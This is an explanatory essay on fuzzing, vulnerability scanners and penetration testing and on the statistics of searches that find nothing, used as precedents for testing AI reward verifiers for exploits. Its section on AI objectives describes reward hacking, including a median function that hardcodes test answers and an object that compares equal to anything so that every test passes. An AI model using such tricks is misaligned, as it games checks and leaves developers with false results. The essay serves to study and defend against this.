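# Fuzzing and penetration testing as precedents for automated exploit-finding in AI

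## How fuzzers, scanners and penetration testers search, and what it means to test an AI objective

Security testing means searching software for weaknesses before attackers find them. Fuzzers are programs that feed other programs malformed input to see what breaks, and scanners are programs that check machines against lists of known weaknesses. Penetration testers are people whom an organisation pays to break into its own systems. Fuzzing goes back to the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Barton Miller and colleagues ran 88 programs on random strings and crashed more than 24 percent of them (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, *Raise or Check?*, 2026).

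Developers train many AI models by having a program score the models' answers. A flaw in that program can let a model get a high score without doing the task, so some researchers now use AI models to look for such flaws in advance, much as fuzzers, scanners and penetration testers look for flaws in software.

Searches of this sort usually end because time or money runs out and nothing new has turned up for a while. Finding nothing new may be weak evidence about what a more skilled attacker would find later, and the gap in skill can be large. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark of vulnerability finding, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Software that passed its tests in January 2025 now faces much more capable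 searchers.

### The fuzzing loop

How far a clean result carries depends on how the search works, and fuzzers are the easiest searchers to take apart. Here is an invented parser, the part of a thermostat's software that reads incoming messages:

```
parse(msg):
    if msg[0] is not '#':      reject
    if msg[1] is not ':':      reject
    if msg[2] is not a digit:  reject
    n = the digit in msg[2]
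    write the next n characters into label, padding with blanks
```

The programmer set aside eight characters of memory for `label`. A message that starts with `#:9` makes the parser write a ninth character into the memory just past that space. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. If an attacker can use it to cause harm, it is a vulnerability, and a working method of doing so is an exploit.

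A coverage-guided fuzzer (or greybox fuzzer) starts with a few sample inputs called seeds. Say the tester supplies the word `hall`. The fuzzer copies the seed and mutates the copy by flipping a bit or by inserting, deleting or replacing a character. It then runs the parser on the result, while small probes inserted by the compiler at the branches record which parts of the code ran. Most mutants, such as `hxll`, fail the first check as the seed did, and the fuzzer discards them. Eventually a mutation produces `#all`, which passes the first check and reaches a line that no earlier input had reached. The fuzzer adds `#all` to its pool of seeds and starts mutating that as well. Replacing one character at a time, it gets from `#all` to `#:ll` and then to `#:9l`. After each run, a check called an oracle determines whether the input exposed a fault, most simply by detecting a crash.

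Coverage feedback matters because it turns one very unlikely event into several mildly unlikely ones. Suppose each mutation replaces one of the four characters with one of 256 possible values. A mutation then puts a particular character in a particular place once in 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, so the three steps to `#:9l` take about 3,000 tries if the fuzzer always mutates its newest seed. Guessing whole strings at random would take 256³ tries on average, nearly 17 million.

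*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) models how many mutants of a seed it takes, on average, to find a new path through the program. If each mutant has probability p of taking a new path, the average is 1/p. For a program that crashes only on the four characters `bad!`, a fuzzer that generated just that many mutants from each seed would need about 4,000 inputs, while a random one would need about 4 billion. In practice nobody knows p. The widely used fuzzer AFL generates a roughly constant number of mutants each time it picks a given seed, and at 64,000 per seed it needs about 256,000 inputs to find the same crash. AFLFast, the paper's modified version of AFL, generates few mutants from a seed at first and exponentially more each time it picks that seed again.

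Even with feedback, a short run can stop just before it finds a failure. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, ran two fuzzers on nearly the same `bad!` program for 30,000 inputs each. The fuzzer without feedback covered two statements and the one with feedback covered four, but neither triggered the crash. The fuzzer with feedback had got as far as `bad4u`, one character away from the crash, so a tester who stopped there would have seen 30,000 clean runs and missed the failure.

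Coverage is also a coarse measure. The common fuzzers track edges, which GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* defines as transitions between basic blocks of code. A fuzzer that tracks only edges treats `#:4l` and `#:8l` as the same input, so it has nothing to guide it towards the 9. GitHub gives the example of a function that ran 1,910 times under a fuzzer without failing, although it divides by zero when one field is exactly 4,312 bytes long.

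### What the harness reaches and what the oracle notices

To test a code library, a fuzzer needs an entry point, called a harness. This is a small program, often a single function, that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the code under test. According to the manual for *libFuzzer*, the LLVM compiler project's fuzzer, a harness must tolerate any input, including empty and enormous ones, and must never exit, because the fuzzer calls it repeatedly in the same process. It should also be fast and behave the same way each time. The manual advises keeping each harness narrow, with a separate one for each data format.

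People usually write the harness, and their choice of which functions it calls limits what the fuzzer can find. If the thermostat's software also has a function that writes messages, but the harness calls only `parse`, the fuzzer won't find a flaw in the message-writing function however long it runs.

The oracle also limits what a fuzzer can find. When the parser writes a ninth character into the eight-character `label`, the character may well land on a byte that the program does not need just then, and the program carries on with no visible error. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss the bug. Testers therefore compile the program with a memory-error detector, the best known of which is AddressSanitizer. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, explains that the tool surrounds each object in memory with forbidden areas called redzones. It also keeps a compact map,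 the shadow memory, in which one byte describes the state of eight bytes of real memory, and it inserts a check of that map before reads and writes. The eight characters of `label` have the shadow value 0, which means the program may access all eight. The ninth falls in a redzone, so the check fails and the program stops with an error report. The tool also quarantines released memory for a while, so that late uses of it fail the same check.

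Serebryany and his colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed programs by 73 percent on average, and LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of a factor of two. The tool produces no false alarms, but it misses some errors. A write that overshoots by hundreds of bytes may jump over the redzone into another valid object, and a program that allocates a lot of memory can flush the quarantine before it uses the freed memory.

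The bugs a fuzzer finds depend on what its oracles can detect. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues classified 23,907 bugs that fuzzers had found in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020. About 52 percent were timeouts, exhausted memory and similar failures, which mainly stop a program from working. Overflowing writes like the one in the thermostat, which can let an attacker run their own code, made up 2 percent. Other detectors catch undefined arithmetic, the use of uninitialised memory, and threads that interfere with each other. None of these detectors would flag a login page that accepts the wrong password, because accepting it causes no memory or arithmetic error.

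### OSS-Fuzz

Ding and Le Goues took their dataset from OSS-Fuzz, a free service through which Google has fuzzed open-source software since 2016. A project's developers write the harnesses and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz builds the project, once a day by default, and runs the fuzzers. When an input triggers a failure, the service discards duplicates, shrinks the input to a minimal version, searches the project's history for the change that introduced the bug, and files a report. It publishes the report once the developers have fixed the bug or 90 days have passed.

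Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page reports that the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs as of May 2025. In August 2025 the service covered 1,320 projects, according to Kato and colleagues. In July 2026 Google began attaching AI-written patches to some of the service's reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced the change in *From Finding to Fixing* and put the service's false positive rate near zero.

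These numbers are large, but the search behind them is rather uniform. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that more than 99 percent of the projects use libFuzzer, alone or alongside other fuzzers. The search is also not always quick. Kato and colleagues cite an earlier study of OSS-Fuzz in which the median bug took 324 days from introduction to repair, even though developers typically needed only about two days once they had the report. Part of that delay may come from code that existed before fuzzing began. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, found that a substantial number of bugs predated the project's enrolment, which led to a high detection rate early on.

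### Scanners and penetration tests

A scanner explores much less than a fuzzer. It probes a machine or an application and compares the responses with signatures of known weaknesses, such as an outdated version of a web server. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scanners report many weaknesses that don't exist and miss many real ones, and their users have to keep the signatures up to date. Because signatures match only recorded weaknesses, a scanner can't find a zero-day, which is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it.

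NIST also warns that scanners find "surface" vulnerabilities, which exist in isolation, and rate each one separately. Several low-risk weaknesses may add up to a serious one, so someone reading the scan can come away falsely confident. The guide recommends penetration testing to address this problem. In a bulletin about the guide, NIST (2008) similarly distinguishes scanning, which looks for potential vulnerabilities, from penetration testing, which can confirm that they are real.

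A penetration test is an authorised attack by hired testers within an agreed scope and time. For example, an online shop might hire two testers for two weeks. The contract allows them to attack the website and the order database, but not staff email or the delivery company's systems. The testers start with a scan, which finds three problems and rates them all as minor: an error page that reveals staff usernames, a login form that permits unlimited guesses, and an administration page that anyone on the internet can open. The testers collect the usernames, guess one person's password, log in through the administration page and read the customers' orders. Then they stop and write a report on what they found, how to reproduce it, how serious it is and how to fix it.

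That report is better evidence than the scan because it contains an attack that worked, but it only records what two people managed in ten working days within the boundary the client set. A real attacker might take a year, or come in through the delivery company. A test's representativeness is how closely the tester's search resembles the searches of later attackers, and even a long, expensive test can be unrepresentative.

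### An AI objective as the thing under test

An AI system's objective is what its developers train or score it to achieve, as they wrote it in a reward function, a grader or a verifier (a program that checks the system's output and awards the reward). The written objective often differs from what the developers meant.

Take a simple coding task. The instruction is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier runs three unit tests, small checks that each compare the function's result with a known answer, and pays a reward of 1 if all of them pass:

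```
median([3, 1, 2])    == 2
median([5])          == 5
median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

An honest solution sorts the list and takes the middle value, or the average of the middle two. But this one also earns the full reward:

```
def median(xs):
    answers = {(3,1,2): 2, (5,): 5, (4,1,3,2): 2.5}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]
```

It stores the three expected answers and looks them up, so it fails on any other list. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

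Suppose the developers notice and add a hundred secret tests. The lookup table no longer works, but another exploit still does. In the programming language Python, a function can return an object built to count as equal to anything compared with it. Every test then passes, including the secret ones, because each test is a comparison and the object determines the result. The secret tests block the first exploit but leave the verifier open to this one, which takes more knowledge of the language to find.

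In security terms, the verifier is the software under test, and a model assigned to search it for exploits is the tester, like the fuzzer or the two people at the online shop. The attacker is a later, more capable model that developers train or score with the same verifier. This model needs no ill will to exploit the verifier, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. If one attempt in ten thousand happens to return the always-equal object, that trick can become common by the end of training.

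The harness also has a counterpart in the set-up that decides which files and tools the testing model may access. The comparison is weaker for the oracle. When AddressSanitizer stops a program, a memory error has occurred, but a pass from the verifier doesn't show that the solution earned it, because the verifier's judgement is what is in doubt. The search therefore needs a second, better judge, such as a larger set of tests or a person who reads the code, and it will find only the exploits that this judge can detect.

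### What a test could predict

Whether testing works as a forecast of attacks depends on what it is meant to forecast. There are at least three possibilities: that flaws exist, which flaws attackers will use, and how many flaws remain.

One example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, even if the tester was nothing like a real attacker. The input `#:9l` proves that the parser has an overflow, and the lookup table proves that a model can cheat the median verifier. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that there are no flaws, as the 30,000 clean runs on the `bad!` program illustrate.

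Predicting which flaws attackers will use is much harder, because the flaws a tester finds must be representative of the ones attackers would find. Different searchers find different flaws even in the same code. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared a fuzzer and an AI system that Google regularly runs on the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser. The overlap was 25 percent in the bugs they had reported over six months, and roughly 60 percent in experiments designed to measure it more fairly. In the median task, a tester that knows only about lookup tables would lead the developers to write secret tests, and the later model would pass those tests with the always-equal object.

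Estimating how many flaws testing has missed requires statistics. The chance that faults remain and that someone will find them after testing is usually called residual risk, and a fuzzer's records provide some evidence about it. When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a small program-analysis tool, 30 percent of the paths it found had come up in just one generated input, which suggests that many other rare paths had not come up at all. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how to turn counts of these one-off discoveries into an estimate of residual risk, even for a campaign that has found no vulnerability. The estimate applies to the next input from the same fuzzer, though, so it may not hold for an attacker who draws inputs from a different distribution.

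## The statistics of a search that finds nothing

Anyone who certifies software has to decide when a search that has found nothing has gone on long enough. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who studies fuzzing, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. He wanted to know what was guaranteed when the fuzzer found nothing. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no acceptable level of residual risk. The individual researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

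In the statistical work, residual risk is the probability that the next test input triggers a bug, given that no earlier input has. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing which inputs trigger the unknown bugs. There is also an old argument that nobody can estimate it. The computer scientist John Rushby pointed out in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour is continuous. Software has no such continuity, so a test reveals little beyond the run it produced. Böhme replies that statisticians now have estimators that don't need continuity. It is easy to contrive a program with a branch that almost never runs, but typical programs in Böhme's experiments did not behave like that.

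### Testing as species discovery

The estimators come from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In one survey that Böhme cites, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest, and counted 6,144 species. Even a sample that large can miss rare species.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzing campaign as the same kind of survey. Each test input is an animal, and the program's behaviour on that input is its species. The tester chooses what counts as a species, such as a path through the program or a kind of crash. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species a fuzzer has already found carry information about the ones it hasn't.

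The quantity to estimate is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input belongs to a species the fuzzer has not seen before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out an estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War:

```
estimated discovery probability = f1 / n

f1 = number of species seen exactly once (singletons)
n  = number of inputs so far
```

The Fuzzing Book checks this Good-Turing estimate on a toy version of the wartime problem, in which each message has one of 17,576 three-letter keys and some keys are much more likely than others. After 2,000 messages, the simulation had produced 1,009 different keys, 802 of them only once. The estimate was therefore 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 412 had a key not seen in the first 2,000.

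This works because an input removed at random from a finished campaign of n inputs can stand in for a new one, provided the fuzzer draws every input independently from the same distribution. The removed input's species is missing from the other n − 1 inputs only if it was a singleton, and the chance of having picked a singleton is f1/n.

The algebra gives the same answer. Suppose species i turns up with probability p_i on each input. The next input is the first of its species if that species comes up now and missed all n earlier chances. A species is a singleton if it came up on one of the n inputs and missed the other n − 1. Summing over all species gives:

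```
average discovery probability after n inputs = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n
average value of f1                          = Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)
average value of f1 / n                      = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)
```

The first and last lines differ by a single factor of (1 − p_i), so on average the estimate is very slightly too high. The derivation assumes nothing about how many species exist or how common they are.

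Suppose a fuzzer without feedback sends 1,000 inputs to a program, and they take eight different paths 700, 200, 60, 30, 6, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two paths were taken only once, so the discovery probability is about 2/1,000, or 0.2 percent. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species as f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here that gives 4/2, or about two undiscovered paths. Putting both estimates into Böhme's extrapolation formula gives a discovery probability of about 0.07 percent after another 1,000 inputs. A tester could set a threshold in advance and estimate how much more fuzzing it would take to reach it.

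### When discovery probability bounds the risk

A new path is usually harmless, so discovery probability and residual risk are different quantities. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out how they relate:

```
residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate
```

The coverage rate is the average number of new code elements, such as branches or basic blocks, that the next input reaches. One input can reach several at once, so the coverage rate is at least as large as the discovery probability.

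The left-hand inequality holds if every input that triggers an unfound bug also counts as a discovery. This is true when the bug is in code the fuzzer has never reached, but it may not be when the fuzzer has already covered that code. GitHub's division by zero, which happens only when a field is exactly 4,312 bytes long, is a bug of the second kind. Suppose a simpler program reads a number from 0 to 65,535 and divides by that number minus 4,312. The program has no branches, so the first input covers all of it, and the probability of reaching new code is zero from then on. The residual risk remains 1 in 65,536 until the fuzzer tries 4,312, so the bound fails.

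Böhme makes the inequality true by counting an input that exposes an error as a species of its own, even if it takes a familiar path. Every newly triggered bug is then a discovery. But the tester still has to estimate the inequality's middle term from counts, and a bug that no input has triggered adds nothing to them. In the division example there are no singletons after the second input, so f1/n is zero. Lee and Böhme avoid zero estimates by setting the number of singletons to at least 1. After 100,000 inputs the estimate would then be 1 in 100,000, which is still lower than the true risk of 1 in 65,536. About 22 percent of campaigns would reach 100,000 inputs without finding the bug.

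A cruder bound does cover this bug. If each input independently has probability r of triggering some bug, the chance of n clean inputs is (1 − r)^n, which falls below 5 percent once r exceeds roughly 3/n. So 100,000 clean inputs give an upper limit on r of 3 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the coverage. The true risk in the example, about 1.5 in 100,000, is below that limit.

How often this matters depends on how many bugs covered code contains, and it seems to contain many. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) followed several fuzzers for 72 hours. Code coverage was largely flat after the first six hours, but Honggfuzz and AFL++ kept finding bugs, so at least some of those bugs were probably in code that earlier inputs had run. A tester watching only coverage would have had little reason to continue.

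### Counting inputs instead of code

The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high. The derivation above assumed that each input belongs to one species, but a real input may run thousands of code elements. If testers treat each element as a species, f1/n estimates the coverage rate, which can be much larger than the discovery probability.

Lee and Böhme illustrate the problem with an imaginary program in which most inputs take short paths and a few take paths about 1,000 elements long. The first input covers 23 elements, all of them singletons, so the estimate is 23/1, which can't be a probability. After 99 inputs there are 4 singletons and the estimate has settled at 0.04. The hundredth input is the first to take a long path, and it raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21. The formula counts this one unusual event about a thousand times because the elements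 on the long path are executed together.

Lee and Böhme solve this by counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton, however many each contains. In the example, the hundredth input raises that count from 2 to 3 and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. A naive implementation would have to record every element that every input covered. They instead keep a running list of groups of singletons that first appeared together. They also skip elements whose behaviour follows from their neighbours in the program's structure, which cut the number of elements to watch by 43 percent on average.

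They tested the estimator on eight open-source programs from FuzzBench, a standard benchmark for fuzzers. They switched off the coverage feedback in AFL++ so that it drew from a fixed distribution, and repeated each campaign 20 times. To measure the true discovery probability after n inputs, they ran another n and counted how many reached code that the first n had not. In one run on the font library FreeType, 24 hours of fuzzing produced 425 singletons, but these came from 59 inputs. Of the next n inputs, 58 reached something new. The older estimate would have been about seven times too high, while the new one was almost exact.

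The difference matters most for deciding when to stop fuzzing. On the database SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimator's figure fell to that level after 7.2 minutes, and Good-Turing's after 355.9. On the network library libpcap, both estimators did badly because fuzzing without feedback found so little that they had hardly any data to work with.

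Discovery probability is still only a rough proxy for the risk of a bug. Lee and Böhme ran the same comparison on four programs in which a fuzzer without feedback could find bugs within 24 hours. Both estimators overestimated the measured risk, as the inequality predicts. Good-Turing was too high by factors of roughly 120 to 3,600, and the new estimator by factors of roughly 40 to 350. Because the programs were selected this way, the result is weak evidence about bugs like the one in the division example. A bug too rare to show up in the experiment could not add to the measured risk.

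### Fuzzers that learn

We have assumed so far that the fuzzer draws its inputs from one fixed distribution. Coverage-guided fuzzers don't, because each seed they add changes what they generate next.

The thermostat parser shows how the residual risk can rise while a campaign finds no bugs. The overflow needs a message that starts with `#:9`. While `hall` is the only seed, a fuzzer that replaces one character at a time cannot produce such a message, so the chance that the next input triggers the bug is zero. Once the fuzzer has reached `#:ll`, each mutant of that seed has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering it.

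An estimate based on the whole history can lag far behind the current rate of discovery. Suppose a fuzzer needs a million inputs to get past one hard check, and one in a thousand mutants of the successful input reaches new code. Right after the breakthrough there may be only one singleton, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reaches new code is one in a million. The true chance is one in a thousand if the fuzzer mutates the new seed next.

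*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. It found that estimators built for fuzzers without feedback substantially and systematically understate the risk of a greybox campaign. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk falls to the permitted level, the true risk might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer to fall that far.

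Böhme's earlier results were more reassuring. In the experiments for *STADS*, the greybox fuzzer AFL ran on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates had fairly low bias, which shrank as the campaigns went on. The findings may conflict less than they seem to. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues note in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026) that adaptive bias diminishes during a campaign, so it would do the most harm to a tester who wants to stop early.

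The 2021 paper proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts only singletons that appeared since the fuzzer last added a seed (or since the last few additions). The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate count for each seed and averages the results, giving more weight to seeds the fuzzer picks more often. In the original experiments, Mean Local did best, and Reset sometimes gave estimates that were too low.

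Lee and Böhme later retested Reset and Mean Local on their eight programs, this time with the fuzzer's feedback switched on. They also tested a new version of Mean Local that used singleton groups in place of singletons. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, Reset's estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600, while Mean Local's were too high by a factor of about 70 and the new version's by about 33. For a security tester, an estimate 33 times too high wastes machine time, but one 2,600 times too low could lead someone to certify a device that falls far short of the required standard.

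Even the best of these corrections can be very inaccurate on a particular program. On the compression library zlib, the new version's average error was more than 7,000 times the true value. Lee and Böhme attribute much of the error to newly added seeds. The fuzzer has no record for a seed it hasn't mutated yet, so the formula assigns that seed a high default value. As new seeds keep arriving, the total stays inflated.

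Another way to judge a campaign that finds nothing is to estimate how much of the program the fuzzer could ever reach and compare that with what it has reached. Existing estimates of this maximum tend to be too low, which makes a campaign look more complete than it is. Earlier work proposed waiting until the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that feedback contributes little after that. The rule makes sense when all elements are equally likely to be seen. With 1,000 such elements, the two counts become equal after about 2,000 draws, when the fuzzer has seen roughly 271 elements once and 271 twice, and has missed 135. From then on, elements seen once outnumber those missed, so their count is an upper bound on the number missed. In real programs, some elements are far more likely to be seen than others, so the rule is only a conjecture.

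Attanayake and colleagues published their plan for testing this conjecture as a registered report, before they had results. They will run AFL++ with and without feedback and check whether the two estimates of reachable code agree when the counts cross. Because both estimates could be wrong in the same way, they will also generate ten artificial parsers in which they know exactly how much code is reachable, though these don't reproduce the way data flows through real software. Each program will get 30 runs of at least a week.

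### The cost of the next bug

If a tester continues searching, the next discovery will probably take more resources than the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, described the cost of discovering vulnerabilities as exponential.

Suppose a program has one bug that an input triggers with probability 1 in 1,000, another at 1 in 10,000, another at 1 in 100,000, and so on. The first takes about 1,000 inputs to find, the second about 10,000, and the third about 100,000. Ten times as many machines will find all the known bugs ten times faster, but in the original amount of time they will find only about one new bug.

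Coverage measurements follow a similar pattern. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to predict how quickly a campaign will still be reaching new code at a later date. The researchers shuffled stretches of the fuzzer's records to remove the trend that learning creates, and estimated the coverage rate for each stretch. The estimates fell roughly along a straight line when plotted against time on logarithmic axes, and the researchers extended that line to predict later rates. On four of five programs, the error was at most a tenth of that of the standard method from ecology.

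A straight line on such a plot means the rate falls as a power of time. If the slope were exactly −1, the rate after time t would be c/t for a constant c, and total coverage would grow as c × ln(t). Each doubling of the campaign's length would then add the same amount of new coverage. The second day would add as much as hours 12 to 24 did, and the next equal gain would take two more days.

*Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) concludes that for organisations with many programs to test, it is generally cheaper to look for some bug in a large collection of programs than for a deep bug in a few, because each further bug in a heavily fuzzed program costs substantially more to find. This is sensible budgeting advice, but a tester who follows it may stop working on a program because it has become expensive, even though plenty of bugs remain.

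Under this model, a long run without a new bug can also be weak evidence that none remain. If a fuzzer has found the first three bugs and the next one turns up once in a million inputs, it will more often than not run another 500,000 inputs without finding anything. A tester used to finding a bug every few thousand inputs might think the search was finished.

### From the tester's next input to the attacker's

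All of these estimates concern the next input from the tester's own fuzzer. Böhme states that they apply to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. They also cover only bugs that the oracle can recognise and inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, its estimate of residual risk doesn't cover that vulnerability.

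It helps to write the two risks side by side. Let P(x) be the probability that the tester's next input is x, and let Q(x) be the same probability for the attacker. Then:

```
tester's risk    R_P = Σ P(x)
attacker's risk  R_Q = Σ Q(x)

(both sums run over every input x that triggers a remaining bug)
```

Testing can estimate R_P. To bound R_Q from that estimate, the tester needs to know how much more often the attacker tries the dangerous inputs than the tester does. If Q(x) is never more than W times P(x) on those inputs, then R_Q is at most W × R_P. But W can be arbitrarily large, and if the attacker tries a dangerous input that the tester's fuzzer never generates, P(x) is zero and no finite W exists.

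Suppose a program has two bugs. Bug A crashes the program on a common kind of malformed message, and the fuzzer and the attacker are equally likely to hit it. Bug B triggers only when two fields in a message agree in an unusual way. The fuzzer almost never produces such a message, but the attacker has read the code and tries one about once every hundred attempts.

| | Tester, per input | Attacker, per attempt |
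|---|---|---|
| Bug A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Bug B | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Total risk before testing | 0.0010001 | 0.011 |
| Total risk after the tester fixes bug A | 0.0000001 | 0.010 |

Suppose the tester runs 100,000 inputs, which are almost certain to expose bug A and have about a 1 percent chance of exposing bug B. The tester fixes A and never sees B. The chance that the tester's next input exposes a bug has fallen by a factor of 10,000. For the attacker's next input, that chance has fallen by only about 9 percent, from 0.011 to 0.010, and the attacker has a 63 percent chance of success within 100 attempts. The tester could not learn this from their own statistics, even if those were accurate.

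Real searchers can differ by more than the invented ones, even when neither is an expert. Lee and Böhme measured the same programs with AFL++'s feedback off and on. On SQLite with feedback off, about 1 in 10,000 later inputs, averaged over a campaign, reached code not yet covered at the time of measurement. With feedback on, about 1 in 10 did. On libpcap, the figures were about 1 in 36 million and 1 in 51. These figures measure reaching new code, not finding bugs, and those with feedback on are inflated because the fuzzer returns repeatedly to code it has just found. Still, a tester who fuzzed libpcap with feedback off would have estimated a very low probability of discovery, and an attacker could have made that estimate irrelevant by turning feedback on.

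If the tester could draw inputs from Q, the tester would be estimating the attacker's risk directly, which is the statistical case for representative testing. Böhme more modestly suggests combining estimates from several fuzzers that explore different parts of the input space, and measuring how much their searches overlap. The estimate would then apply to a wider range of attackers, but still not to those who search in a way that none of the fuzzers do.

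### One attacker against a large testing team

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that a lone attacker can have an advantage over a much larger testing team, even without a better way of searching. The attacker needs only one bug that the team has missed, so the team has to find every bug that the attacker might.

Invented round numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a large product has 100,000 bugs, and each takes 100 million hours of searching to find on average. The attacker works alone for 1,000 hours a year, and the team, with about 2,500 full-time people, puts in 5 million. Everyone searches in the same way.

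With that many bugs, a search finds about one per 1,000 hours of work, so the attacker can expect to find about one a year. The team's chance of finding any particular bug in a year is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9 percent. It will find nearly 4,900 bugs but has a 95 percent chance of missing the attacker's. At this rate, the team would need about 60 years to have a 95 percent chance of finding that bug.

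The conclusion depends heavily on the product having a great many bugs that are each very hard to find. Suppose instead that it has only 1,000 bugs and each takes a million hours to find on average. The attacker still finds about one a year. But the team now has a 99.3 percent chance of finding any given bug within the year, so the attacker's bug will almost certainly be one the team already knows about.

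The attacker's results look the same in both cases, but the team's would differ if its members searched independently and recorded every find, including repeats. They would make about 5,000 finds in the year either way. About 95 percent of those would be of bugs that nobody else on the team had found if there were 100,000 bugs, but under 1 percent would be if there were 1,000. This share is the Good-Turing estimate again, with bugs as the species. The team could use it to estimate how likely its next find was to be new and, as long as the attacker searched in the same way, how likely the attacker's was too. The overlap between the bugs that different people find is some of the best evidence on whether real attackers do search in the same way.

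## Experiments that set tools and hired testers on the same target

Researchers have set scanners, students and working professionals on the same targets to measure how much their findings overlap. In some cases the researchers already knew where the flaws were, so they could also count the ones everybody missed.

### Eleven scanners on a website with planted flaws

Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, built a photo-sharing website called WackoPicko with 16 deliberate vulnerabilities. Several allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in other visitors' browsers. Others allowed SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes a command to the site's database. The site also had an administrator account with `admin` as both username and password, and a discount coupon that a customer could apply to the same order repeatedly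 until the price reached zero.

The researchers ran eleven scanners on the site, ranging in price from free to tens of thousands of dollars. Each scanner got three attempts. It had only the home page's address on the first attempt, and also had a working login on the second. Before the third, a person opened every vulnerable page while the scanner recorded the traffic, so the scanner didn't have to find those pages itself.

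No scanner found more than six of the 16 flaws in any of its attempts, and all eleven together found eight. A group of students with average security skills found 15. The one they missed let anyone with the web address of a high-quality photo open it without paying.

The scanners mostly found the same flaws. They made 50 detections, counting each flaw once for each scanner that found it, and only one was of a flaw that no other scanner found. The Good-Turing estimate would therefore give another scanner's next detection a 1 in 50 chance of being new. That may well be right for a twelfth scanner of the same sort, but the scanners had missed eight flaws, half the total, and the students found seven of them. Agreement among similar searchers can mean that they have found all the flaws they are able to find, even though others remain.

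The scanners missed some flaws because they never reached them, as a fuzzer with a narrow harness would. For example, they couldn't upload a picture, so they never tested the flaw in the upload feature. They missed other flaws because they couldn't recognise them. NTOSpider logged in as `admin` with the password `admin` but didn't report it, apparently because it couldn't tell that the login had worked. To recognise the coupon flaw, a scanner would need information about how the shop is meant to work, namely that it shouldn't give its photos away. Burp, the only scanner that found a way to run system commands on the server, did so by sending a command that takes a long time and detecting that the page loaded slowly.

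These scanners are old, and Doupé and colleagues deliberately hid some of the flaws behind pages that are hard for a program to reach, so the detection rates are weak evidence about a scanner bought today. The gap between the scanners' agreement and their success at finding flaws is more worrying, because a tester who doesn't already know what the flaws are sees only the agreement.

### Four techniques on one medical records system

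Real software comes with no complete list of its vulnerabilities, but using it avoids the suspicion that the researchers planted unusual flaws. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied four techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code.

| Technique | How it works | Vulnerabilities | Missed by the other three techniques | More severe |
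|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Two tools search the source code for suspicious patterns | 823 | 822 | 142 |
| Exploratory testing | People attack the running program and decide what to try as they go | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Systematic testing | People write test cases from a security standard and then carry them out | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Dynamic scanning | Two tools send generated inputs to the running program | 23 | 13 | 17 |

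Static analysis found by far the most vulnerabilities, but more than four-fifths of them were minor. Exploratory testers found the most severe ones.

The four techniques found 1,033 distinct vulnerabilities, and only 30 of these were found by more than one technique. Static analysis shared just one vulnerability with any of the others. It was an error page that reveals information about the system, and all four techniques found it.

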